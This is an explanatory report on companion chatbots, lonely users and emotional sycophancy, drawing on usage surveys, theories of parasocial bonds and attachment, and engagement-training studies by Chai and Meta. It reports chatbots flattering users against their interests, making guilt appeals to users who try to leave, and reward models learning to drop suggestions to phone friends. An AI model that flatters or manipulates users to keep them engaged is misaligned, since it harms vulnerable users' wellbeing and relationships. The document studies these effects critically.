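# Companion Chatbots, Lonely Users and Emotional Sycophancy

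## Companion chatbots, loneliness and emotional sycophancy explained

A companion chatbot is a program that people talk to mainly for friendship, romance or emotional support. Some chatbots, such as Replika and Character.AI, are sold for this purpose. Many people also confide in general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, which can also write code or plan a holiday. Lonely people have an obvious reason to try either kind. Critics fear that companies have an incentive to keep these people as users, and that flattery is the easiest way to do it.

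### Flattery, warmth and empathy

In a constructed example, a man who moved to a new city six months ago and knows almost nobody there writes to a chatbot. His oldest friend, Mira, has cancelled dinner for the second time this month, and he is thinking of cutting her off. The chatbot might reply, "You deserve so much better. She's shown you who she is. I'm always here for you." Or it might say, "Twice in a month hurts. But last week you told me her father was in hospital. Could you ask how she's doing before you decide anything?"

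Both replies are warm, and both show empathy in the everyday sense because they respond to his feeling let down. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report from a technology commission of Virginia's legislature, instead uses the term "emulated empathy", because the model predicts words that will evoke a feeling and has no human experience behind them.

The flattering reply endorses his conclusion, although what he has already told the chatbot points the other way. This is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to say what pleases the user at the expense of truth or the user's interests. Emotional sycophancy is the same tendency applied to feelings and relationships, in the form of uncritical validation, flattery or professed devotion. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes sycophantic answers as ones that reflect a user's stated preferences rather than factual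 accuracy. That description works well for arithmetic but less well for Mira, because no reference book settles whether to drop a friend. Whether a reply is sycophantic in that case depends mostly on whether it sacrifices the user's interests.

So nobody can identify emotional sycophancy from tone alone. A curt "Yes, end it" would be sycophantic without being warm, and if Mira had treated him badly for years, "you deserve better" might be good advice. The closing line, "I'm always here for you", is relationship-seeking behaviour, a category that covers anything a chatbot produces that invites a personal bond, such as self-disclosure or professed attachment. This is separate from sycophancy because a chatbot can invite a bond and still disagree with its user.

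The Next Web's *AI chatbots are quietly becoming the uninvited third person in people's relationships* (2026) describes experiments by Stanford researchers in which a single exchange with a sycophantic chatbot made people less willing to make amends.

### Who uses these products, and for what

Replika, which the company Luka released in 2017, gives each user one persistent character. The free version plays a friend, and paying users can make it a partner, spouse, sibling or mentor. Character.AI hosts a large library of characters for role-play, many of them written by users or borrowed from fiction. Chai, a smaller app, also lets people write characters and chat with other users' characters. Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2024), in *Chatbot Companionship*, cite company figures of over 30 million registered Replika users by August 2024 and over 20 million for Character.AI that March. Replika's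 total passed 40 million in 2025. A registered account may belong to someone who opened the app once, so these totals overstate regular use, perhaps by a lot.

ChatGPT is far larger than Replika, with more than a billion users according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). In 2025, OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* listed "self-expression" among the chatbot's niche uses. Company data reported by Newsday in 2026 show that this category more than doubled between August 2024 and June 2026, to 9% of all messages. It covers casual chat, relationship advice and personal reflection, so it is much broader than companionship. Even so, a small share of ChatGPT's traffic could exceed all of Replika's. JCOTS argues that policy should not separate companion products from general-purpose chatbots that people use for company, because the risks come from the same underlying technology and design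 features.

Survey estimates of companionship use vary widely, mostly because the questions differ. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults for the Pew Research Center in February 2026. It found that 49% used chatbots and 10% used them for emotional support or advice, rising to one in five among adults under 30. Only 4% used them for companionship, according to Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*. *About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support* (Silberling, 2026) cites another Pew study, which found that 16% of US teenagers used chatbots for casual conversation.

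Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) classes 27% of internet-using US adults as "AI companion users", compared with Pew's 4%. The survey counted anyone who had used a chatbot in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes, including to amuse themselves. Two-thirds of this group had used AI for entertainment, but only 20% had turned to it when lonely and 9% for romantic chat. Those two shares are about 5% and 2% of internet-using adults, so Elon and Pew roughly agree on these narrower uses.

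Verasight's *Few Americans have used AI companion apps* (2026) is harder to reconcile with either. In that survey of 1,000 adults, 35% had tried an "AI companion app" and 8% called themselves frequent users, though some respondents may have counted ChatGPT as one.

Bengio and colleagues cite a survey by Liu and colleagues to show why people use companion chatbots. It recruited 404 adults, nearly all American, who had used such a chatbot at least weekly for a month or more. Curiosity about the technology made up 31% of the reasons for starting, entertainment 26% and companionship 12%. Companionship made up 10% of the reasons for continuing. These figures look like shares of all the boxes ticked, and each person could tick several, so the proportion of people who wanted company is probably higher. The term "companion chatbot" also fits the sample loosely, because the most common product in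 it was Snapchat's My AI, an assistant inside a messaging app.

Averages also hide differences among users. Liu and colleagues sorted respondents into seven clusters by psychology and usage. Three clusters, with 39% of the sample, had high loneliness, and these were the people who described going to chatbots for companionship. The hypothesis about lonely users concerns this minority, so a finding about the typical user may not apply to them.

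### Measuring loneliness

Loneliness is the distress of having less or poorer social connection than one wants. Social isolation means having few social contacts, whether or not this is distressing. A widower with one visitor a week may be content, while a student in a crowded house may be miserable. The two are only loosely related. Liu and colleagues found that people with social networks one standard deviation larger were about a third of a standard deviation less lonely, after controlling for personality and chatbot use. Neuroticism, a tendency towards anxiety and low mood, predicted loneliness slightly more strongly than network size did.

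Researchers usually measure isolation by counting a person's social contacts. The Lubben scale, which Liu and colleagues used, has six questions about how many relatives and friends a person hears from, can confide in and could call on for help. The standard measure of loneliness is the UCLA Loneliness Scale. In its eight-item version, people rate how often statements such as "I lack companionship" or "There is no one I can turn to" apply to them, and researchers add up the ratings. None of the eight items contains the word "lonely", but researchers can instead ask a single direct question, such as "How often do you feel lonely?"

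A single question about loneliness is quick to answer, so researchers can repeat it daily without exhausting participants. But some people will not admit to being lonely when the question uses the word, and one answer on a short scale is a noisy measurement. The time frame also matters. Fifteen pleasant minutes with a chatbot can easily change the answer to "How lonely do you feel right now?" but are much less likely to change a score based on statements about life in general.

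One weakness of the UCLA scale is that its statement "There is no one I can turn to" does not specify a human being. The scale predates Replika and its rivals by decades. A devoted Replika user could disagree with the statement because they can turn to Replika. Their loneliness score would then fall with no change in human contact, while their score on the Lubben scale, which covers relatives and friends, would stay the same. Two studies of the same users could therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on which scale they used. Whether the lower loneliness score counts as relief is partly a question of values.

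### How ratings and revenue shape a chatbot

A chatbot starts as a language model that developers have trained to predict the next word of a vast body of text. To make it useful, they then collect human judgements. Raters see two replies to the same message and pick the better one. From many such choices the developers train a reward model, a second model that predicts which replies will score well. It gives each reply a number $r$, fitted so that the chance of a rater preferring reply A to reply B is

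$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If 60% of raters prefer the flattering answer about Mira, its score is about 0.4 higher. The developers then adjust the chatbot to produce high-scoring replies, with a penalty for straying too far from the original model. This step can greatly magnify a mild preference. Suppose those two replies were the only options, equally likely at the start, and the penalty had a weight of 0.1. The policy with the best score after the penalty would give the flattering reply about 98% of the time. No step in this process measures whether the man was better off a month later. Bengio and colleagues note more generally that training objectives often capture only part of what developers intend. Companies can also use signals from ordinary users, such as thumbs-up clicks or whether the person sent another message.

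Companion products earn money mainly from subscriptions, often with a free tier that leads users towards paid features such as romantic roles. Some also sell advertising or in-app purchases. Investors look at user numbers as well as revenue, which matters for young companies like Character.AI. Engagement is how much people use a product, measured in messages, session length or time spent. Retention is the share of users still there after a set number of days. More engagement brings in more advertising money because advertisers pay for attention. But a subscriber on a flat fee who chats all night costs more in computing than one who chats for ten minutes, so the company profits most from a light user who never cancels. Companion companies therefore have a stronger commercial reason to retain users than to make them talk endlessly.

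### The hypothesis in four links

Put together, the argument that loneliness and commerce produce flattering, habit-forming chatbots has four links:

1. Lonely people turn to chatbots.
2. They reward affirmation, by rating it highly, chatting longer or coming back.
3. Companies optimise for that reward.
4. The resulting behaviour deepens dependence or loneliness.

Each can hold or fail separately, and a failure changes the diagnosis without necessarily clearing the product.

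Some evidence suggests that lonely people turn to chatbots. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie and Husser, 2026) reports in the Elon survey's full tables that 29% of companion users with low sociability had used AI when lonely, compared with 15% of those with high sociability. Because everyone in that comparison was already a companion user, it cannot show who becomes one. Some users also have partners. Utah Policy's *Secret Soulmates* reports a survey in which 15% of Americans aged 18 to 30 who were dating, engaged or married regularly chatted with a simulated romantic partner. The claim that lonely people turn to chatbots would be weaker if lonely people in the general population used them for company no more than others of the same age who use chatbots equally often.

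The claim that lonely users reward affirmation is about behaviour, and people's stated opinions are a poor guide to it. More than a third (35%) of the companion users surveyed by Elon University said their chatbot at times agrees with them too much, yet they were still using it. An experiment would weaken the claim if lonely users rated the honest reply about Mira as highly as the flattering one and returned to it as often. If lonely people and others preferred flattery equally, sycophancy would still be a problem, but loneliness would have no special part in causing it.

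Companies have records of what they optimise for, but most are private. In the Elon survey, 27% of companion users said their chatbot at times seems to want to keep them talking, but that impression is not evidence of anyone's intent. Documents showing that companies routinely gave up engagement or retention to protect users would weaken this link. So would proof that flattery is just as strong in models whose developers never used engagement data, because the cause would then be training on human approval, with or without a profit motive.

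People are emotionally dependent on a chatbot when they need it for comfort so much that they are distressed without it or the rest of their life suffers. Bengio and colleagues cite an OpenAI estimate that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users, or about a million people, show signs of heightened emotional attachment. In *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness*, Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026) found that 39% of US adults think chatbots do more to hurt people who use them for loneliness, while 19% think they do more to help. Most US adults have never used a chatbot for loneliness themselves.

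Correlations between heavy use and loneliness cannot show whether chatbots make people lonelier, because lonely people turning to chatbots would produce the same pattern even if the chatbots had no effect on them. Liu and colleagues found only a small correlation, 0.10, between session length and loneliness, and it was no longer statistically significant after they controlled for personality, social network and problematic use. Better evidence would come from a long randomised trial comparing a flattering chatbot, an honest one and none at all. If the people with the flattering chatbot ended up no lonelier than the rest, saw their friends as often and could give it up without distress, that would be strong evidence against the fourth link.

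## Theories of why people bond with a chatbot

### Radio hosts and lonely listeners

Research on one-sided bonds began with radio and television. In 1956 the social scientists Donald Horton and R. Richard Wohl published an essay about programme hosts who greeted viewers, looked into the camera and chatted to them. Viewers often responded as though the host were in their living room. Horton and Wohl called this a "simulacrum of conversational give and take" (quoted in Hippel, 2003, *Parasoziale Interaktion*). They watched and listened to programmes but ran no experiment. They thought that for most people such encounters complemented ordinary social life.

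One of Horton and Wohl's examples, the popular 1951 American radio programme *The Lonesome Gal*, comes close to a companion chatbot. A woman's voice addressed each listener as her lover. Horton and Wohl thought that programmes like it targeted isolated people and tried to prop up their self-esteem with "the most blatant reassurances", an early form of emotional sycophancy.

Later researchers separated two ideas that the essay had combined. Parasocial interaction is the mistaken sense, during an encounter with a media figure, that the exchange goes both ways. A parasocial relationship is a one-sided bond that persists between encounters. A viewer who answers a newsreader's "good evening" is having a parasocial interaction, and one who misses her while she is on holiday has a parasocial relationship. The most widely used questionnaire does not clearly distinguish the two. In 2016 Dibble, Hartmann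 and Rosaen found that it mainly measured how much viewers liked a character.

Horton and Wohl also suggested that socially awkward or isolated people might use media figures to make up for a lack of company. This became the compensation hypothesis, which holds that lonely people form stronger parasocial bonds. AURA Lab's reference entry *Parasocial interaction* concludes that research has not consistently supported it. Rubin, Perse and Powell's 1985 survey of local television news viewers found no link between loneliness and parasocial interaction with a favourite newscaster. However, *Loneliness to consumption intention*, a paper on companion apps, cites a finding that lonelier audiences rely more on parasocial relationships.

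The hypothesis may have failed these tests because researchers measured the wrong kind of loneliness. Stein, in *Feeling better…but also less lonely?*, points out that they concentrated on loneliness as a lasting trait. A television show might help someone through one bad evening without changing that trait. Consistent with this, an experiment by Derrick, Gabriel and Hugenberg (2009) found that people who had just recalled a fight with someone close to them had a smaller drop in mood and self-esteem if they then thought about a favourite programme. If compensation works over a single evening, a chatbot is better placed to provide it than television was, because it is available at the moment the person feels lonely.

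### Treating machines as people

Other research suggests that people need not be lonely to bond with a chatbot. In *The Media Equation* (1996), Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass argued that people automatically apply social rules to computers, even though they know computers are not people. In one experiment, participants worked through a lesson with a computer and then rated its performance. Those who gave their ratings on the same computer were kinder than those who used a different computer or a paper form, although participants denied that they would be polite to a machine. People are similarly kind when a colleague asks them how he or she did.

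Nass and B. J. Fogg also tested flattery in *Silicon Sycophants* (1997). Forty-one people did a cooperative task with a computer that gave them either praise or neutral feedback. The researchers told some of the people who were praised that the praise had nothing to do with the quality of their work. These people still felt better, thought they had performed better and liked the computer more than the people who got neutral feedback. They responded similarly to participants who believed the praise was sincere.

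If that result carries over to chatbots, users would reward flattery whether or not they were lonely, and even when they saw through it. But the sample was small, and people may respond less socially to a technology as it becomes familiar. Heyselaar (2023) repeated the politeness experiment and found that people no longer treated desktop computers politely. That failed replication may not apply to chatbots, because a chatbot that converses fluently is a much stronger social stimulus than a desktop computer.

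Loneliness is also part of the three-factor theory of anthropomorphism, which Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed in 2007. Anthropomorphism means attributing human characteristics, such as intentions and feelings, to something that is not human. The first factor is how readily the thing brings to mind what we know about people, for example because it has a voice or a name. The second is the wish to understand and predict it, which is why people attribute spite to a laptop that crashes. The third is the need for social connection, so people who lack company should be quicker to attribute a mind to a machine.

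In a very small 2008 study, Epley and colleagues found that lonelier people rated gadgets, such as an alarm clock that rolls away from its owner, as more humanlike. Bartz, Tchalova and Fenerci (2016) found the same correlation in a larger sample. They also found that people anthropomorphised less after thinking about a close, supportive relationship, which is better evidence that social connection affects anthropomorphism. Neither study used anything that talks. A chatbot's fluent language strongly prompts almost everyone to think of it in human terms, which could leave less room for loneliness to make a difference.

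People may also bond with a chatbot without believing that it has a mind. *She's Like a Person but Better* (2025), a study of Replika and ChatGPT users, describes participants who formed deep attachments while denying that chatbots had "real" human qualities. This finding fits Reeves and Nass's theory better than that of Epley and colleagues. It also suggests that a notice saying "this is an AI" would do little to prevent attachment, because these users already knew that.

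### Confiding in a chatbot

People grow close partly by telling each other things. In a 2013 study by Sprecher and colleagues, some pairs of strangers took turns asking and answering personal questions, while in other pairs only one person disclosed and the other listened. The pairs who took turns liked each other more. Taking turns matters because each disclosure is a small risk, and answering it with another shows trust.

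A chatbot can get people talking about themselves by appearing to disclose something about itself, even though it has no past to reveal and risks nothing. Youngme Moon (2000) had a computer present facts about itself before it asked personal questions. For example, it displayed a message saying that its full processing power was rarely needed, then asked about the person's biggest disappointment in life. People gave more intimate answers than when the computer asked without the preamble. A companion character that claims to have had a hard day uses the same technique, but its disclosure sounds much more personal.

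In the best-known account of intimacy, Reis and Shaver (1988) argued that closeness requires both disclosure and the discloser's feeling that the other person understands, validates and cares about them. A chatbot can produce that feeling without having anything to confide. Ho, Hancock and Miner (2018) had 98 people talk online with a partner they believed to be either a chatbot or a person, though a person always wrote the replies. Participants who talked about their emotions benefited about equally in both cases. So believing that they were talking to a chatbot did not take away the benefit, at least in one session with replies of human quality.

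Validation from a chatbot trained to please is less informative than validation from a friend, because a shameful confession could have appalled the friend, while the chatbot would have accepted nearly anything. The user also has nobody to comfort in return, and many people value being needed. SmarterArticles' *Social Junk Food* (2026) reports a study in which the users who confided most in companion chatbots had the lowest well-being, but unhappy people may have more to confide.

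### Whether "parasocial" is the right word

Schramm's *Parasocial Interactions and Relationships* explains that broadcasting is one-sided because the performer cannot receive the viewer's reaction. Talking to a chatbot is not one-sided in this way, because the chatbot answers, can draw on earlier conversations, and adapts to the person using it.

Horton and Wohl described parasocial interaction as "one-sided, nondialectical, controlled by the performer, and not susceptible of mutual development". Conversation with a chatbot does not meet the second condition, because the chatbot's replies depend on what the user has just written.

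Who controls the conversation is harder to judge. Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026), in *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, built a companion called Day and had 22 adults chat with it for a month, for about 75 hours in total. Participants changed the subject, set limits and sometimes trolled it, while Day followed conversational strategies that the researchers had written. Unlike television viewers, who know that a programme has a script, participants were not told about these strategies at first. Yun and colleagues concluded that the two sides negotiated control turn by turn. When they revealed the strategies, some participants felt empowered and others felt manipulated.

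Defenders of the term "parasocial" can reply that "one-sided" refers to care, not messages. *Human-AI attachment* (2026) takes this view and defines the bond as one-way and non-reciprocal however much the AI responds. The man in the earlier example may worry about his chatbot, but it does not worry about his quarrel with Mira. On this view, interactivity makes the illusion that Horton and Wohl described more convincing, but the relationship is still one-sided.

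Both sides are partly right. "Parasocial" captures the imbalance of care between user and chatbot, but not the fact that they converse. The choice of term also affects which evidence counts, because researchers who adopt "parasocial" may also adopt decades of mostly reassuring findings about television audiences. Those findings, and the weak link between loneliness and bonds with newscasters, are weak evidence about chatbots because newscasters could not converse with individual viewers.

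### Attachment and caregiving

Attachment theory began as an account of infants and their carers, and psychologists later extended it to adult relationships. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) applies it to companion chatbots. An attachment has four markers: people try to stay close to the attachment figure, suffer when separated from it, turn to it for comfort (a safe haven), and draw confidence from it to explore the world (a secure base).

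De Freitas finds all four among chatbot users. In interviews with 14 Replika users, some described keeping the app open while they worked or talking to it every night before bed. In a survey, Replika users felt closer to their chatbot than to anyone except a family member, while ChatGPT users ranked ChatGPT below every human relationship. Replika users also expected to mourn their companion more than any other technology, though less than a pet. Many users report getting comfort from their chatbot. De Freitas acknowledges that the evidence for a secure base is the weakest. It includes a survey in which 18% of teenagers had used AI companions to practise social interactions.

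He goes further and calls these chatbots "hyper" attachment objects. They combine seven features that he thinks intensify bonds, including constant availability, validation and apparent empathy, and in his comparison no person, pet, celebrity or object has all seven. This classification does not measure how strong the bonds are. His own survey supports a more modest claim, since family members and pets still ranked above the chatbots. The respondents were also active Replika users, who had chosen a companion app and stayed with it.

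De Freitas's more original idea concerns caregiving. People want comfort when they are distressed, but they also want to give it when someone else seems to need it. Companion apps can exploit this when a user tries to leave, with lines such as "I exist solely for you, remember?" Leaving then means giving up a source of comfort and abandoning someone who appears to be suffering. If he is right, a chatbot could keep people using it without agreeing with anything they said, so removing flattery would leave part of the problem in place.

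### Attachment and addiction as disputed labels

A team led by Onour Impram and Attila Szabo disagrees with De Freitas about whether these bonds amount to attachment. The team reviewed 12 original studies of robots and chatbots in a 2026 paper in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*. They concluded that people do form meaningful bonds with these systems, but that the studies do not establish either true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction (Dolan, 2026, *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*).

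The review applies essentially the same four markers as De Freitas, so the disagreement is about how much evidence each marker needs. Keeping an app open at work looks like staying close to an attachment figure, but people also keep their email open without being attached to it. De Freitas draws his evidence for the markers from separate studies of different people. A stricter test would look for all four in the same users and check that they need this particular chatbot rather than any pleasant distraction.

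The review has its own limits. It is a critical narrative review, so the team interpreted the studies without pooling their results. Two of the 12 studies were preprints. The records of the original literature search had not survived, so the team rechecked every source, dropped two and added one it had overlooked. The final set is not exhaustive. The team therefore concludes that researchers have not yet demonstrated attachment or addiction, which leaves open whether some users have either.

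Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, distinguish escapist role-play, "pseudosocial" companionship and endless question-and-answer sessions. According to Neuroscience News, they compared 334 Reddit posts with six components of behavioural addiction, including conflict and relapse. Some writers had become anxious when they tried to quit, or reported damage to their work, studies or relationships. The researchers selected posts by people who already called themselves addicted or feared they were, so the posts show that some people have serious trouble stopping but not how common this is. Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming “AIholic”*, question whether "ChatGPT addiction" is a sound concept.

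Questionnaires make the dispute harder to resolve. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* notes that many scales of AI dependence are adapted from scales for social media, smartphone or internet addiction. Others measure emotional closeness rather than dependence. In *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence*, Liu, Shih and colleagues (2026) surveyed 666 adults in China using six indicators of problematic dependence. These included impaired control, but also feeling understood, which a satisfied user would report too.

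*A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* uses a stricter definition that reserves "dependence" for cases with impaired control or harm to daily life, so distress at losing a chatbot is not enough. When Replika's maker removed erotic role-play, users reacted with grief and anger, which *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* compares to withdrawal. But people also grieve when a partner leaves, and that is not usually taken as proof of addiction. How long the distress lasts and whether the person can adapt would be more informative than how bad the first week was.

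### Predictions that could fail

The compensation hypothesis predicts that lonelier people will form stronger bonds with chatbots, or at least that people will turn to chatbots more on lonely days. *Pathways of long-term AI virtual companion app use on users' attachment emotions* (Liu, Lo and colleagues, 2026) reports that, among 612 people surveyed in China, stronger attachment went with less loneliness (a standardised coefficient of −0.32). This seems to contradict the hypothesis, but if companions relieve loneliness, the most attached users could have started out the loneliest. To find out, researchers would need to measure loneliness before people first open the app.

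Reeves and Nass's account implies that flattery should work about equally well on lonely people and everyone else, and should still work after a warning that the praise is automatic. A trial in which the warning removed the effect would be evidence against this account. According to the three-factor theory, lonely people see more of a mind in the chatbot and bond with it for that reason. Reminding users of a close friend should then weaken both the impression of a mind and the bond. If loneliness predicted bonding just as strongly among users who saw no mind in the chatbot, the theory would not explain their attachment.

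A study could test the role of mutual disclosure by comparing two equally attentive versions of a companion chatbot, only one of which produces stories about itself. If users felt equally close to both, mutual disclosure would matter less than feeling understood.

Attachment theory predicts that users will seek out their companion chatbot most when they are upset, resist swapping it for an equally capable one, and become more confident in the rest of their lives. Users who accepted a replacement within a day or two would be better described as having a habit than an attachment.

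De Freitas makes two predictions about caregiving. A chatbot's guilt appeals should keep users chatting longer if experimenters have first strengthened their attachment to it, for instance through personalisation. Feeling responsible for the chatbot should also help explain why some users withdraw from other people, even after researchers account for how much comfort those users seek from it. His account would be much weaker if attached users found the guilt appeals merely irritating and left as quickly as everyone else.

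## Training experiments: what optimising for engagement or approval teaches a chatbot

A chatbot can learn habits that keep people attached, even if nobody designs them in, when developers train it on records of what kept earlier users talking. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023), published by Chai Research, the company behind the Chai app, gives an unusually detailed account of such a system and reports tests on the app's users.

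### How Chai selected engaging replies

The team's main measure was mean conversation length, the average number of messages a user sends in a session. For a set of sessions $D$, where $|C|$ is the number of user messages in session $C$,

$$\text{MCL}(D) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{C \in D} |C|$$

A few enormous conversations can swing this average, so they left out any that ran past 100 messages.

The chatbot itself was GPT-J, an open language model with 6 billion parameters. The team trained it further on novels, because training on ordinary dialogue had made it bland. They then needed examples of engaging replies. Paying people to rate replies would have been slow and expensive, so they took the labels from users' behaviour. In a conversation with $T$ exchanges, the chatbot's reply number $i$ gets the label

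$$y_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } T - i \geq K \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $K$ is the number of further messages the user must send for the reply to count as engaging. If $K$ is 1, every reply counts except the last one in the conversation. A $K$ of 2 worked best in the tests.

Next they trained a reward model, built on the small language model GPT-2, on millions of these labelled replies. It takes in the latest part of a conversation and a possible next reply, and estimates the probability that the reply will earn a 1:

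$$R(r_i) = P(y_i = 1 \mid r_i, \text{conversation so far})$$

In best-of-$N$ selection, the chatbot drafts $N$ replies to each message, the reward model scores them, and the app sends the highest-scoring one. This changes what users see without changing the chatbot's parameters. Chai normally used four drafts. Using 16 lengthened conversations by about a further 14%, but took four times as much computing.

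The abstract reports conversations up to 70% longer and retention up by more than 30%. The detailed results show a gain in length of at most 54%, in a test that also used a better chatbot. The retention figure comes from a 30-day test on new users, which compared a chatbot without a reward model to three versions with one. The first reward model predicted whether the user would continue, the second predicted whether the user would accept the reply without pressing a "retry" button, and the third predicted both.

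| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| User continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User does not retry | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes, so a 30% gain would turn a retention rate of 10% into 13%.

Selecting for continued conversation lengthened chats the most but improved retention the least. People came back more when the system avoided replies they would have rejected. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) found a similar pattern among users of Microsoft's earlier chatbot Zo, where those with the longest sessions had fewer sessions, though this is only a correlation. A company whose income depends on retention may therefore gain little from longer chats.

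Irvine and colleagues did not measure flattery, loneliness or well-being. Their reward model may have given higher scores to flattering replies, or to funnier or more suggestive ones. GPT-J was a weak chatbot by current standards, so some of the gain probably came from screening out nonsense. The experiment is good evidence that a company can raise engagement by selecting replies for it, but it does not show which qualities of the replies raised it.

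### A helpful reply that counts as a failure

A hypothetical example shows the flaw in the labelling rule. A woman who lives alone opens the app on a Sunday evening and writes that her flat is too quiet. In one version, the chatbot replies, "I've been thinking about you all day. Tell me everything," and she sends twelve more messages. In the other, it replies, "Didn't your sister say Sundays were good for a call? Try her now," and she closes the app and phones her sister.

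With $K$ set to 2, the reply that kept her talking gets a 1 and the reply about her sister gets a 0. An incoherent reply that made her give up would also get a 0. Adding the retry button does not help, because the combined label still requires her to continue. The retry label alone would give both replies a 1, since she rejected neither.

One bad label among millions has little effect, but if suggestions to contact another person usually end the session, the reward model will learn to score them low, and selection will then remove nearly all of them. Suppose a quarter of the chatbot's drafts contain such a suggestion and the reward model always ranks those drafts below the rest. Without selection, users would see the suggestion a quarter of the time. If the highest-scoring of four drafts is selected, they see it only when all four contain it, which happens $0.25^4$, or 0.4%, of the time.

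Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived the general rule. Let $g$ be 1 for replies with some trait and 0 for the rest, and let $U$ be the proportion of possible drafts that score no higher than a given one. Best-of-$N$ selection changes how often the trait appears by

$$N \cdot \text{Cov}\left(g,\, U^{N-1}\right)$$

where the covariance is over the chatbot's unselected drafts. The trait spreads if it is over-represented among the drafts with the highest scores. In the example, replies that keep the woman in the app go from 75% to 99.6%. Selection cannot create a trait, however. If the chatbot never drafts a certain kind of reply, the covariance is zero and nothing changes.

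### Whose preferences fill the data

Chai's dataset has one row for each chatbot reply, so a person who talks all night contributes far more rows than someone who drops in for five minutes. If a share $p$ of users is lonely and each of them sends $m$ times as many messages as other users, their share of the data is

$$\frac{pm}{pm + 1 - p}$$

With $p = 0.10$, a tenth of the users supply 47% of the data when $m = 8$ and 18% when $m = 2$.

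These values are illustrative, but use of Chai was very uneven. Irvine and colleagues found that on one day in October 2022, half of all conversations had ten messages or fewer, while 1.2% had more than 500. That 1.2% must have contained more messages than the shorter half combined. Nobody checked whether the people in those long conversations were lonely. In a survey, Liu and colleagues found only a weak correlation between loneliness and session length, which suggests that $m$ is well below 8.

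Lonely users' share of the data also matters only if they reward different replies from everyone else. Even then, the reward model takes the recent conversation as input, so it can learn that people who sound lonely reward one kind of reply and people who sound busy reward another. Lonely users could then get different treatment even if they supplied a small part of the data.

### Hearts, thumbs and ten-minute windows

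Meta has tried other signals on real users, with different side effects. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of the company's assistant on "love" reactions, the heart emoji users can attach to a reply. They chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week. They combined the reward model for hearts with separate ones for helpfulness and safety.

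In a live test, the version that put the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them. The most visible change was a bubblier, more positive tone. Its scores for helpfulness and safety fell. The reward model for hearts sometimes gave lower scores to justified refusals, because users rarely give a heart to a refusal.

Strong training on hearts also produced repetitive farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Users often give a heart when they are finishing a conversation, so saying goodbye earned a reward. Chai's rule would have penalised these farewells. A chatbot trained on user feedback can therefore learn to prolong conversations or to end them, depending on which user signal its developers reward.

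A later Meta system came closer to Chai's. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company tuned AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger for engagement. Meta chose training examples using one model that predicted whether a user would continue within ten minutes of a reply and another that predicted thumbs-up reactions. The main reward came from trained annotators who picked the more engaging of two replies, because behavioural signals were noisy. Seven of the eight versions released between July 2024 and April 2025 increased engagement in week-long tests, by up to 19.4% on a measure of engagement depth. Chai went on to measure the average time spent per visiting user, according to *Blending Is All You Need* (2024).

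These studies show that two companies successfully optimised social chatbots for engagement, which supports the third link in the hypothesis. None of them tested whether the chatbots agreed more with users who were wrong, so the case that optimising for engagement produces sycophancy depends on other experiments.

### Why human ratings favour agreement

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) recounts that Sharma and colleagues examined existing human preference data and found that people tended to prefer replies that matched the user's views. This preference may be innocent, because users are often right and a good reply to a correct statement agrees with it.

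Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tried to separate deserved from undeserved agreement. They used an automated grader to judge whether each user's claim was valid and how far each reply agreed with it. People preferred the more agreeable reply in a larger share of comparisons than the less agreeable one. The gap was 10.6 percentage points among paid crowdworkers in a dataset from Anthropic, 8.6 among members of the public voting on Chatbot Arena, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which draws on annotators in five countries. In all three datasets, the two replies most often agreed with the user equally. The gap was often widest when the user's claim was valid.

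The overall preference for agreement is therefore weak, but it was much stronger on Chatbot Arena when users made invalid claims about moral or interpersonal matters. The gap there was 23.4 points, compared with 3.4 points among the crowdworkers, while people in Community Alignment slightly preferred the less agreeable reply. This category is the closest to the case of the man who wants to drop Mira. Chatbot Arena voters are also the most like a companion app's customers, because they choose between replies in their own conversations and nobody supervises their choices. Ratings from such people may favour flattery much more than ratings from annotators with careful instructions.

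Shapira and colleagues worked out when optimisation magnifies a mild preference of this kind. They proved that light optimisation makes a chatbot more sycophantic if the reward model, on average, scores agreement with false beliefs above correction. In their computational experiments, such gaps were common and shifted the chatbot's behaviour in every configuration. They also calculated the smallest penalty on agreement that would stop sycophancy from rising, so the amplification is not inevitable. The best-known commercial case of a chatbot that became too agreeable is OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update.

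Developers can make a chatbot sycophantic even without training it on user feedback. Many now have one AI model grade another's replies during training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus, a model made by Anthropic, to write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and empathy. Their request did not mention sycophancy, but the instructions for supportiveness rewarded replies that "validate their views" and penalised replies that challenged the user's position.

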